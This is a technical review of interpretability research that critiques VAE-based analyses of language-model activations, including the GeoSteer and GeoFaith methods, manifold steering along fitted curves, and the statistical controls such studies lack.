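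Activations for faithful and unfaithful reasoning may still differ in spread. Suppose the two kinds of reasoning are equally common and occupy separate latent regions of similar size, but the activations for unfaithful reasoning spread only half as far in every direction. The decoder's output then moves about half as far per latent unit in that region, which halves R. R would be lower because these activations were more alike, not because they were less curved.

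Lv and colleagues also search for geodesics in a graph of neighbouring codes, where paths can zigzag. If all 32 latent dimensions are active, two random codes are about 8 ± 1 units apart. With a flat decoder whose gain is 1, a path of two 5-unit steps between them would have a ratio of 1.25, and a path of three such steps would have a ratio of about 1.9. If unfaithful traces form a denser group, their paths may need fewer steps. C would correct for differences in the decoder's gain but not for zigzagging, so the comparison should also match pairs by their number of steps.

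The way the team built the two sets is another reason for caution. According to their appendix, the input for a faithful example is only the original problem, while the input for an unfaithful one also includes an answer hint or a hallucinated response. In both cases they take the activation at the last token of the input. The two sets of activations therefore follow different kinds of text, and the added text could cause a difference in R even if the quality of the reasoning had no effect.

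## Does acting through a latent space show that the network uses it?

Changing a latent coordinate can test whether the later layers of a language model use it, which measuring distances can't do. Two systems from 2026 use a VAE's latent space to try to improve reasoning. GeoSteer pushes activations towards codes associated with good reasoning, while GeoFaith rewards a model during training for finishing its reasoning in a well-supported part of the latent space. Both improved some scores, but the experiments don't show that the latent geometry was responsible.

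### Steering towards better reasoning

Kazama and colleagues trained the VAEs described earlier for a steering method called GeoSteer. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write one sound solution and one deliberately flawed one for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also used it to score every partial solution from 0 to 1 for correctness and consistency. They then fed the solutions to the language model they wanted to steer and recorded its activations. They trained a VAE on these activations, together with a scorer, a second network that predicts the score from the latent code.

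When the language model solves a new problem, GeoSteer encodes each activation, finds the direction in which predicted quality rises fastest, and moves the activation a fixed distance in that direction. Kazama and colleagues measured accuracy and asked GPT-4o to choose between the steered and unsteered solutions, with ties allowed. The table gives the steering strength in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Accuracy, steered (%) | Judge preferred unsteered (%) | Judge preferred steered (%) |
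|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7 | 43.4 (1.5) | 20.55 | 31.61 (5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.0 | 73.8 (1) | 4.25 | 7.66 (3.5) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.0 | 60.0 (10) | 10.01 | 15.31 (10) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.3 | 84.9 (150) | 2.81 | 6.82 (50) |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6 | 88.9 (1) | 0.68 | 2.81 (10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 91.4 (200) | 1.52 | 8.04 (150) |

Only the accuracy gain for Qwen3-1.7B, about 34 of the 1,319 test problems, was statistically significant. The team tried 11 strengths for each Llama model and 8 for each Qwen3 model, and reported the best one separately for each measure. That makes 54 combinations of model and strength for accuracy alone. If steering had no effect and the 54 results were independent, the chance of at least one significant gain would be about three in four. The results are surely correlated, so the real chance is lower, but the significance test makes no correction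 for the number of combinations tried.

Kazama and colleagues conclude that steering improved reasoning without harming final answers, but for Qwen3-4B even the best steering strength lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. That strength was 1, the weakest they tried, which probably changes a Qwen3 model's activations very little. If so, the drop may be mostly noise, and the gains of 0.7 or 0.8 points in three other models may be too.

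The judge's preferences are more consistent, favouring steering in all six models. But they aren't a separate measure of reasoning quality, because the judge was instructed to prioritise a correct final answer. They also conflict with the accuracy figures. At strength 10, steered Qwen3-4B was at least 1.7 points less accurate than the unsteered model, so the judge should have preferred the unsteered solution on at least 1.7 percent of problems, but the table gives 0.68 percent. Perhaps the accuracy measure, which requires an exact match, rejected some correct answers because of their format.

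The scorer may not measure the quality of the model's own reasoning. Its predicted quality scores hardly differed between solutions with right answers and solutions with wrong ones. Kazama and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasoning and correct answers are related but not equivalent. Alternatively, the scorer may have learned to recognise errors that gpt-oss-20b inserted on purpose, which may look quite different from the errors a model makes when trying to answer correctly.

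### A straight push through the encoder

Write e(x) for the encoder's code, Q for predicted quality and α for the steering strength. The update is

x′ = x + α g/‖g‖, with g = J_eᵀ ∇Q(e(x))

where J_e is the Jacobian of the encoder. By the chain rule, g is just the gradient of Q(e(x)) with respect to the activation. The decoder doesn't appear in the formula, and nothing returns x′ to the decoder's surface. The step is a straight line in activation space, unlike the paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which follow fitted curves.

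Leaving out the decoder can greatly change the direction of the push. In the linear example with variances of 100 and 4 and γ = 1, the encoder multiplies the two components by 0.0995 and 0.433. Suppose predicted quality is the sum of the two latent numbers. A GeoSteer push of length 10 moves the activation 2.2 units along the first component and 9.7 along the second, or 0.2 and 4.9 standard deviations. A push of the same length that follows the decoder and raises both latent numbers equally moves the activation 9.9 units along the first component and 1.7 along the second, less than one standard deviation along each.

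The GeoSteer push raises predicted quality more (by 4.4 versus 1.7), but only by moving the activation far outside the region where the VAE and the scorer had training data, which a method meant to keep activations close to the manifold should avoid.

*GeoSteer* (Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito, 2026) describes its update as similar to a natural gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for the geometry of the space. A small step has that form in latent coordinates, because the code moves in the direction J_e J_eᵀ ∇Q. But an ordinary gradient step has the same form in any network that passes its input through a narrow layer, so the description doesn't add anything about the manifold.

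A nonlinear probe with a narrow layer could push activations in the same way. It would keep GeoSteer's encoder and scorer, drop the decoder and the KL term, and be trained on the quality scores alone. The decoder may still help indirectly, because training it to reconstruct activations also affects what the encoder learns. Comparing GeoSteer with this probe would show whether it does, but Kazama and colleagues compared GeoSteer only with no steering.

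Probes without a decoder can steer well in other settings. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with two hidden layers on activations and used its gradient to steer three language models towards particular tones and debating styles. Their method, K-Steering, beat two methods based on fixed vectors in nearly every comparison and tied in one. The main measure was the output of another classifier applied to the final layer. A language-model judge agreed with that classifier in 10 of 15 cases, all chosen because the classifier had found large differences. These results show that gradient steering can succeed without a VAE, but not that a probe would match GeoSteer on mathematics.

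### What a successful push would show

The simplest missing control is a push of the same length in a random direction, which would show whether GeoSteer's direction matters. Another possible control is to steer along the average difference between activations from good and bad solutions. Such baselines can be strong, since *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple methods outperform SAEs at steering.

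To compare steering directions fairly, the activations should be moved a similar distance along each one. When *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) matched these distances, a PCA direction switched Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese in 24.5 percent of examples, compared with 11.2 percent for a mean-difference direction.

*Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with a mean-difference vector on GSM8K. With free-form prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.6 percent with steering and 91.0 percent without it, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4 percent with steering and 54.0 percent without it. These results are at most a hint that GeoSteer's more complex direction is worth having, because GeoSteer used different models and a different rule for when to steer. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its ablation gives Qwen only 76.0 percent at zero steering strength.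 Only a direct comparison on the same models would show whether the more complex direction works better.

Even if GeoSteer beat all these baselines, the network might not use its latent coordinates. Suppose later layers respond to a single direction, and GeoSteer's push has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with it. At strength 150, the push still moves the activation 15 units along that direction. That movement alone could improve behaviour, even if the rest of the push and the latent space that produced it contributed nothing.

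A more specific prediction makes a better test. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation around the weekday circle, they could predict from the circle which of the seven days the model should name. A prediction that reasoning should improve is much weaker, because many different changes could produce that result.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, also tested steering toward specific answers. They trained an encoder so that latent distances matched differences in the language model's output probabilities, for example over the seven weekdays. Steering with this encoder reliably produced the target answer on four tasks involving weekdays, months, letters and ages. At the end of the path, the target's probability was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better of two baselines. This is good evidence of control, but the training tied the latent space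 to the outputs, so the encoder did not find the link to behaviour from the activations alone.

The same team tried 22 encoder settings on 64 principal components of the activations, including one trained only on distances between activations, and none reproduced the effect. The comparison was uneven, so it does not establish that the geometry of activations is not enough for steering. The successful method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the others changed only the part within the 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of the advantage.

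### Rewarding well-supported final states

GeoFaith uses the latent space to judge finished solutions. The first version, *GeoFaith* (2026), trained a separate 8-billion-parameter detector of unfaithful reasoning. In the later version, Lv and colleagues dropped the detector and scored solutions with the language model's own activations and predictions.

They take the activation at the last token of the final reasoning step and encode it with the 32-dimensional VAE described earlier. Several decoders then each predict a mean and a variance for each of the VAE's 256 inputs. The spatial score is

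U(z) = average of ln(mean decoder variance + variance between the decoders' means)

A low value means that the decoders predict little noise and agree with each other. Lv and colleagues found that better reasoning tends to have lower values.

A second, temporal score, computed without the VAE, measures how uncertain the model is about its final answer after each chunk of reasoning. It penalises uncertainty that stays flat, jumps or repeatedly changes direction. The team rescales both scores to the same units and adds them with equal weight.

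They first tested how well the combined score ranks sound reasoning above flawed reasoning on four data sets: two of mathematics, one of logic questions, and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound example ranks above a randomly chosen flawed one, so 0.5 is chance. The results below are averages over the four data sets and include SAPLMA, a neural-network probe trained directly on activations.

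| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and temporal | 0.756 | 0.729 |
| Spatial only | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Temporal only | 0.609 | 0.674 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.718 | 0.678 |

The full score beats the probe on both models, but the spatial part alone does slightly worse than the probe on one and slightly better on the other. That is still a respectable result, since the VAE is trained without labels and probes normally need them. But it doesn't favour a geometric explanation, because a probe with no decoder or manifold ranks the reasoning about as well.

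For reinforcement learning, Lv and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, plus λ times the combined score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all the sampled answers are correct, the correctness rewards cancel and only the combined score determines which answers are reinforced. The division also cancels λ, so the score has full influence on such questions even when λ is small.

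The next table averages results over four benchmarks in mathematics, logic, multi-step question answering and graduate-level science. "Faithful steps" is the percentage of reasoning steps that three language-model judges labeled faithful.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy (%) | Faithful steps (%) | Tokens | Qwen3-4B accuracy (%) | Faithful steps (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 54.7 | 3,500 | 69.6 | 76.9 | 4,900 |
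| With spatial score | 45.2 | 49.7 | 3,200 | 70.1 | 79.9 | 4,400 |
| With temporal score | 46.2 | 47.5 | 1,900 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 3,300 |
| With both | 51.8 | 57.0 | 1,800 | 73.9 | 82.6 | 3,100 |

The combination did well and had higher average accuracy than a competing method that trains on step-by-step judgements of faithfulness. But the spatial score alone lowered accuracy in the smaller model and barely raised it in the larger one. Most of the reduction in length seems to come from the temporal score.

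The two scores give almost no benefit separately, so it is odd that they add more than four points when combined. They may correct each other's weaknesses, but the table has no measure of variation between training runs. The mathematics benchmark has only 40 problems, and three extra correct answers on it account for 1.9 of the 4.9 points the smaller model gained.

GeoFaith also never tests the effect of changing a latent coordinate. Its reward is used to train the language model's weights, and many different weight changes may increase that reward. A gain would show that the score is useful in training, but not that later layers use the latent code.

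### Geometry or unusualness?

The spatial score does not use paths, distances or curvature. Decoders tend to disagree where they had little training data, and they predict a high variance where the 32 latent numbers leave much of the activation unexplained. U(z) is therefore closer to a measure of how unusual or unpredictable an activation is. Flawed reasoning could score badly simply because its activations are more scattered, since there are more ways to reason incorrectly than correctly.

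Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, found a pattern of this kind without a VAE. They sampled 1,000 solutions to a GSM8K problem and compared their final activations. The 913 correct solutions lay an average of 0.249 from a common centre, while the 34 incorrect ones lay an average of 1.029 from it. Their method, Latent-GRPO, rewards answers whose activations lie close to the group's centre. But because most of the answers here were correct, the centre was bound to lie among them. If the model usually made the same mistake on a problem, the method could reward that mistake.

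In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Latent-GRPO reached average accuracies of 44.6 and 66.1 percent, compared with 45.2 and 70.1 percent for GeoFaith's spatial score. This comparison comes closest to testing the spatial score against plain unusualness. But GeoFaith adds its score to a reward for correctness, while Zhang and colleagues designed Latent-GRPO's reward to work without checking answers. That alone could explain the gap in accuracy.

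U(z) can also miss unusual activations, because it depends only on the code. In the linear example with γ = 1, the VAE ignores the component with variance 0.5. An activation 10 units (about 14 standard deviations) from the mean along that component gets the same code, and therefore the same score, as one at the mean. The actual reconstruction error would reveal the difference.

The "faithful" examples in the training data were bare problem statements, but GeoFaith scores activations from the end of a finished solution. Some of these activations may look unusual because of where they occur in the text, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

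Five comparisons would help separate these explanations:

| Replacement for the VAE | What equal performance would suggest | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, without a KL term or latent noise | The Gaussian prior is unnecessary | Neither system |
| PCA with as many dimensions | A curved surface is unnecessary | Neither system |
| Probe without reconstruction | Modelling the activations is unnecessary | GeoFaith's ranking only: about equal to the spatial score |
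| Density estimate on the same inputs | The score measures unusualness | Neither system; Latent-GRPO is only a rough substitute |
| VAE trained on shuffled data | Relations between activation coordinates are unnecessary | Neither system |

For GeoFaith, the plain autoencoder and PCA would need an uncertainty estimate to replace the decoder variances, and reconstruction error would be a natural choice. The density estimate could simply be the distance to the nearest training activations.

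The shuffled VAE needs the most care because shuffling whole activations would only change their order. One would have to shuffle each of the 256 inputs separately across examples, which would preserve each input's distribution but remove the relations between inputs that could form a curved surface. A VAE trained on this shuffled data would then score the original activations. If it ranked sound and flawed reasoning as well as the original VAE did, the ranking could not depend on a surface in the original data.

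## How can real structure be told apart from an effect of the method?

Instead of removing structure by shuffling the inputs, an experimenter can build known structure into the data and check whether a method recovers it. Two studies from 2026 trained transformers on data with known hidden variables. Neither used a VAE, but their networks would make good test cases for one.

### Five hidden factors in each token

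In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated data from five independent random processes. At each step, every process updated its hidden state and emitted one symbol. Three of the processes had three possible symbols and two had four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each with its own token. The transformer received only a sequence of token numbers, with nothing to indicate that each token represented five symbols.

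To predict the next token well, the network has to estimate the hidden states of the five processes from the tokens so far. For a process with three states, the estimate is three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough. Two of the five processes are of a more general kind, but they also need two numbers each. The network would predict equally well whether it tracked the processes separately, which needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or jointly, which needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

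Before training, it took about 100 principal components to explain 95 percent of the variance in the activations. During training the number fell and settled at 11, close to the 10 expected for separate tracking and far from the 135 expected for joint tracking. The network was only 120 units wide, too narrow for joint tracking, so its width could have explained the low number. But networks four times as wide gave similar results.

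Shai and colleagues also varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed, which shows the directions the network uses for that process. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 counted together, so they overlapped very little.

PCA works here because the network stores its estimates in flat subspaces. A VAE should do at least as well. It should find about ten active dimensions over a wide range of γ, since a count that holds at only one setting could be an artifact of the threshold. Each latent dimension should also respond to only one process.

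The second requirement is harder to meet when the processes influence each other. In another experiment, each process depended on those before it in a chain, and the network still represented each one in its own subspace. A linear VAE could mix them up, as it does with features whose directions are not perpendicular. If two estimates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the principal components have variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and with γ = 1 the VAE would drop the second component.

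A third experiment replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so separate tracking no longer gave the best predictions. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded again, recovering the lost accuracy. A VAE fitted at several points in such a run should show the number of dimensions fall and then rise.

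### A ring planted in ordinary text

The output of the five processes does not resemble language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea hid a variable in readable text instead. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. Jerpelea arranged these directions in a ring, and at each token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer, the student, from scratch on this text.

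One control student learned from text that Gemma wrote without steering. A second learned from text steered along the same eight directions for equally long stretches, but the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so its training text included the same eight states but not the ring.

A linear probe identified the active state from the ring student's activations 58 percent of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of Gemma and the switching rule would reach 76 percent. The probe reached 52 percent on the second control, so decoding the state is weak evidence of a ring.

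Jerpelea next averaged the student's activations for each state and plotted the eight averages with PCA. They formed a ring in the right order, but the plot was misleading because activations just after a switch between states may still carry traces of the previous state. The previous state is always a neighbour, so these traces pull each state's average towards those of its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared.

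It was still present in other directions. Jerpelea fitted the averages μᵢ with a circle in the planted order,

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where u and v are any two vectors in activation space. The fit explained 38 percent of the variance between the averages. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the average over all possible orders is always 2/7, or 29 percent, whatever the eight points are. The better evidence is the rank. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the planted order fitted best. In both controls it fell in the middle. Even if one allows for a choice among the student's 12 layers, chance would produce such a result at most once in 210 tries.

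The test for a VAE is whether it finds the ring in the first student and not in the other two. It might well fail, because each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the planted state and most of the variance in the activations comes from ordinary features of language. If the ring's variance is below γ, the VAE will drop it. A VAE trained on all tokens could instead show the false ring that comes from leftover context. Jerpelea's results come from one kind of ring and one teacher model, and Jerpelea did not test whether the student uses the ring.

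VAEs can also be tested on pretrained models in cases where the correct structure is known. The blog post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* describes a model that reads inputs with a known mean and variance. Its activations form a curved surface indexed by those two quantities, and its output probabilities form a similar surface. A VAE that worked would need two latent dimensions for the activation surface.

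### Steering along a fitted curve

For most of what a language model represents, there is no known correct structure to check against, so the next best evidence comes from intervening on the activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted curves to activations and tested whether moving along those curves changes the model's outputs in an orderly way.

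In one study, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

To compare outputs, they used the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

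d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

It is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they have no possible answer in common.

They then replaced activations with points along the curve, for example from Monday to Friday, and compared the results with those from points along a straight line between the same two averages. Along the curve, probability moved from each day to the next, while along the straight line it jumped between distant days, and the most likely token was sometimes unrelated to weekdays. The "deviation" in the table below adds up how far the outputs are from the curve of normal outputs.

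In a reverse test, the team searched for activations that make the outputs follow their own curve, then checked whether these activations lie near the activation curve. The last two columns give R² for that match and for a straight line.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight | Reverse R² | Straight R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
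| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The distance correlations compare distances between answers in activation space with distances along the output curve. The values of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves pass through the answers in the same order, which the researchers supplied. If neighbouring ages are evenly spaced on each curve, the distance between two ages is proportional to the number of steps between them, and the correlation is 1 whatever the curves' shapes. With 91 ages, uneven spacing barely lowers the correlation, which would still be about 0.99 if step lengths varied by 30 percent, independently on the two curves. Repeating the calculation with the ages in a scrambled order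 would show how much of the match comes from the ordering.

The steering results are better evidence because they involve changing the model, but they don't show that the activations form a continuous curve. The curved path from Monday to Friday passes through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and each of these naturally leads the model to output its own day. A chain of short straight lines through the same averages would do the same, so comparing the two paths would show whether the curvature between the averages matters. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company Goodfire's own summary of its study, describes seven clusters arranged in a rough circle, in both the activations and the outputs.

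The set-up makes a match between the two geometries likely, because only about three layers remain after layer 28 and the answer to each task is the concept itself. Goodfire finds the match notable because the geometries did not have to agree. That is true in general, but a match at an early layer, or for a concept like flattery that has no single output token, would be more surprising.

An experiment with made-up structure avoids some of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over them. The model inferred the grid from the prompt alone. Moving along one coordinate of a surface fitted to the activations changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. The grid can't have come from the training data, but the researchers again used its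 known layout to fit the surface.

The method's main limitation is that it needs labels and a known order. Oozeer and colleagues also found no clear benefit from it when they repeated the four tasks. On weekdays, the deviation was 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line. The curve did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. However, neither path put more than 5 percent probability on the target weekday, even at its end, so the weekday comparison is weak evidence about which path is better. The original study had moved the model from day to day without difficulty, so the two teams probably intervened differently.

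Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance how the answers relate to each other, and say that a method that didn't need this knowledge would apply much more broadly. A critic, in the blog post *Single Token Geometry 04*, objects that the curves are only fits to observed activations and outputs, and that the study gives no mathematical reason why the two should match. The shape found by any VAE is also only a fit. It can still be useful, but it needs testing on data not used in the fit.

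### Giving latent distances a target

Oozeer and colleagues wanted to steer along curves without supplying an order. They adapted the geometry-aware generative autoencoder, which trains the encoder e to reproduce a chosen set of distances dᵢⱼ between activations. Its main loss is the average over pairs of

(‖e(xᵢ) − e(xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² · exp(−0.1 dᵢⱼ)

The last factor gives more weight to nearby pairs. A second loss trains a decoder to rebuild the activations.

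A VAE's objective has no term for distances between codes, so they can change without affecting the fit, as in the twisting example. Here, a perfect fit determines every latent distance, leaving only rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole space free, and no prior pushes the codes into a round cloud. But a perfect fit may not exist. For example, four points might lie a quarter turn apart on a hoop of radius 1, with distances measured along the hoop. Two opposite points should be 3.14 apart, with the other two each exactly halfway between them. Those other two would then have to coincide, but they should also be 3.14 apart.

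The team tried two targets. The first is a diffusion distance, which uses only activations. To compute it, one links each activation to its nearest neighbours and runs random walks along the links for a number of steps. Two activations are close if walks from them tend to end in the same places.

The second is the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities. Suppose the model puts 90 percent on the correct weekday and 5 percent on each of its neighbours. Adjacent days are then 0.76 apart, days two steps apart 0.97, and days three steps apart 1. If the model were certain, every pair of days would be 1 apart, and the distances would not form a ring. The circular order in the outputs therefore depends on the small probabilities the model gives to wrong answers.

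Whether the two targets lead to the same geometry is still unknown. Steering failed with both targets when the encoders used 64 principal components, and many of those encoders had not learned their targets well. The correlation between the encoder's distances and the target distances ranged from 0.32 to 0.69 for diffusion and from 0.38 to 0.47 for outputs. An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction reached 0.32 against the diffusion target. The encoder that successfully steered the model was trained on output distances using all 4,096 coordinates, and its correlation was 0.93. The paper reports no run that used diffusion distances with all 4,096 coordinates.

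A simpler way to compare the targets is to correlate the two sets of distances directly, before training any encoder. The diffusion version did show one encouraging sign, which was that the weekdays formed a closed loop in its two-dimensional latent space for each phrasing of the question, even though it had received no labels or order.

The test of the successful encoder also lacks an important control. Oozeer and colleagues compared the encoder's paths between weekdays with paths based on distances computed directly from the language model's last few layers. The two sets of paths differed by an average of only 0.2 percent of the distance between their endpoints. The encoder may have learned the right geometry, or both paths may have stayed close to the straight line from which both searches begin. Comparing them with a straight line through all 4,096 coordinates would settle the question,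 but the team leaves that test for later work.

### Distances based on what the model does

Rescaling an activation coordinate and adjusting the weights applied to it changes ordinary distances between activations but not distances between the model's outputs. No VAE can solve this problem from activations alone. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) argues from this difference between the two distances that behaviour fixes the geometry of the outputs, whereas the geometry of the activations depends on the choice of coordinates.

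A pullback metric can measure a step between activations by how much it changes the language model's output, with the model's remaining layers in place of a decoder. If J_F is the Jacobian of the function F that maps an activation to the square roots of the output probabilities, a small step dx has length √(dxᵀ J_Fᵀ J_F dx), up to a constant factor. Suppose the model is choosing between two answers, and one step changes their probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40, while another step of the same size in activation space leaves them unchanged. The Hellinger distance between the outputs before and after is 0.07 for the first step and 0 for the second.

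*FishBack* (2026) derives a metric of this kind directly from the language model. It contrasts this with the approaches of Wurgaft and colleagues and of Raval and colleagues, which estimate the geometry from a sample of activations and are not guaranteed to find the best way to steer.

A VAE could use the same metric in place of squared error, so that its reconstruction would favour the directions that affect the output. It would then ignore all other directions, even though an activation can carry information that has no effect on the next token but that later tokens will need through attention. A distance that measures effects on outputs also can't be used to determine whether activations form a ring or seven clusters, because that depends on where the activations lie.

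### Controls for a VAE on activations

Work on SAEs shows why controls are necessary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. On real activations, the team compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions did about as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The closest equivalent for a VAE would be to freeze a random decoder and train only the encoder.

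The most useful control for claims about curvature is Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Researchers train the same VAE on an equal number of Gaussian points and repeat every measurement. These points spread further in some directions than others but have no curves, loops or clusters. If they give similar distortion ratios or dimension counts, the original results can be explained without a curved surface. The flat-data calculation already suggests this for the ratios.

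Lv and colleagues support their claim of a low-dimensional manifold with two findings: fewer than 128 principal components, about 3 percent of the number of axes, explain most of the variance, and the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension is low. A Gaussian control with the same covariance would reproduce the first finding exactly, so only the second could distinguish a curved manifold from a flat cloud. Their VAE takes rescaled principal components as input, so each input in its Gaussian control is 256 independent standard normal numbers.

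Separate clusters would also differ from Gaussian data, so such a difference would not prove that there is a smooth manifold. To check whether clusters alone could produce the ring, one can sample from seven Gaussians, each with the centre and covariance of one weekday's activations. If the VAE produces the same ring from these samples, the ring doesn't show that the real activations fill the gaps between the days.

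Repeating the analysis on an untrained network of the same design tests whether the structure comes from learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from transformers with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. One possible reason is that the input text already has this structure and a random network preserves it. Finding the same latent shape in an untrained network would therefore show that the language model didn't have to learn it, but wouldn't prove that the VAE invented it. Shai and colleagues' dimension count passes this test because it fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterwards.

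Changing the prior and β tests how much a result depends on the VAE's objective. A ring that appears with a circular prior but not with a Gaussian one needs other evidence. Some results, including the number of active dimensions, should change with β at some point, but they may hold steady over a wide range of values, and that stability is evidence of real structure. If the eleventh component in Shai and colleagues' network has far less variance than the tenth, a VAE should keep finding ten dimensions as β changes by a large factor. If the variances decline smoothly, as they seem to in most language models, there may be no such stable range and no single correct count.

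Training with several seeds shows whether a result depends on the random start. Raval and colleagues trained several VAEs but averaged their metrics, which hides any disagreement between the models. Lv and colleagues used several decoders on one latent space, so their ensemble can't show whether another encoder would arrange the codes differently.

The last control replaces activations with their reconstructions while the language model reads new text, and measures how much the model's prediction loss rises. Suppose the loss is normally 3 nats per token and rises to 8 when the mean activation replaces every activation. If the VAE's reconstructions give a loss of 3.5, they preserve 90 percent of what the layer contributes by this measure. A VAE with a low squared error could do much worse if it dropped a direction with little variance that later layers use. The text should also include examples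 of the behaviour being studied, because a VAE could lose all information about weekdays and hardly affect the average loss.

| Control | What it can rule out | VAE studies of language-model activations that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | Unequal spread explains the result | None known |
| Untrained network | The result needs no learning by the language model | None known |
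| Other priors and values of β | The result depends on one choice of objective | None known |
| Separate comparison of several seeds | The result depends on the random start | None known |
| Prediction loss with reconstructed activations | The VAE discards what the network uses | Baker and Li |

The synthetic spheres that Raval and colleagues used don't replace the first control, because the team included no flat data with varying spread.
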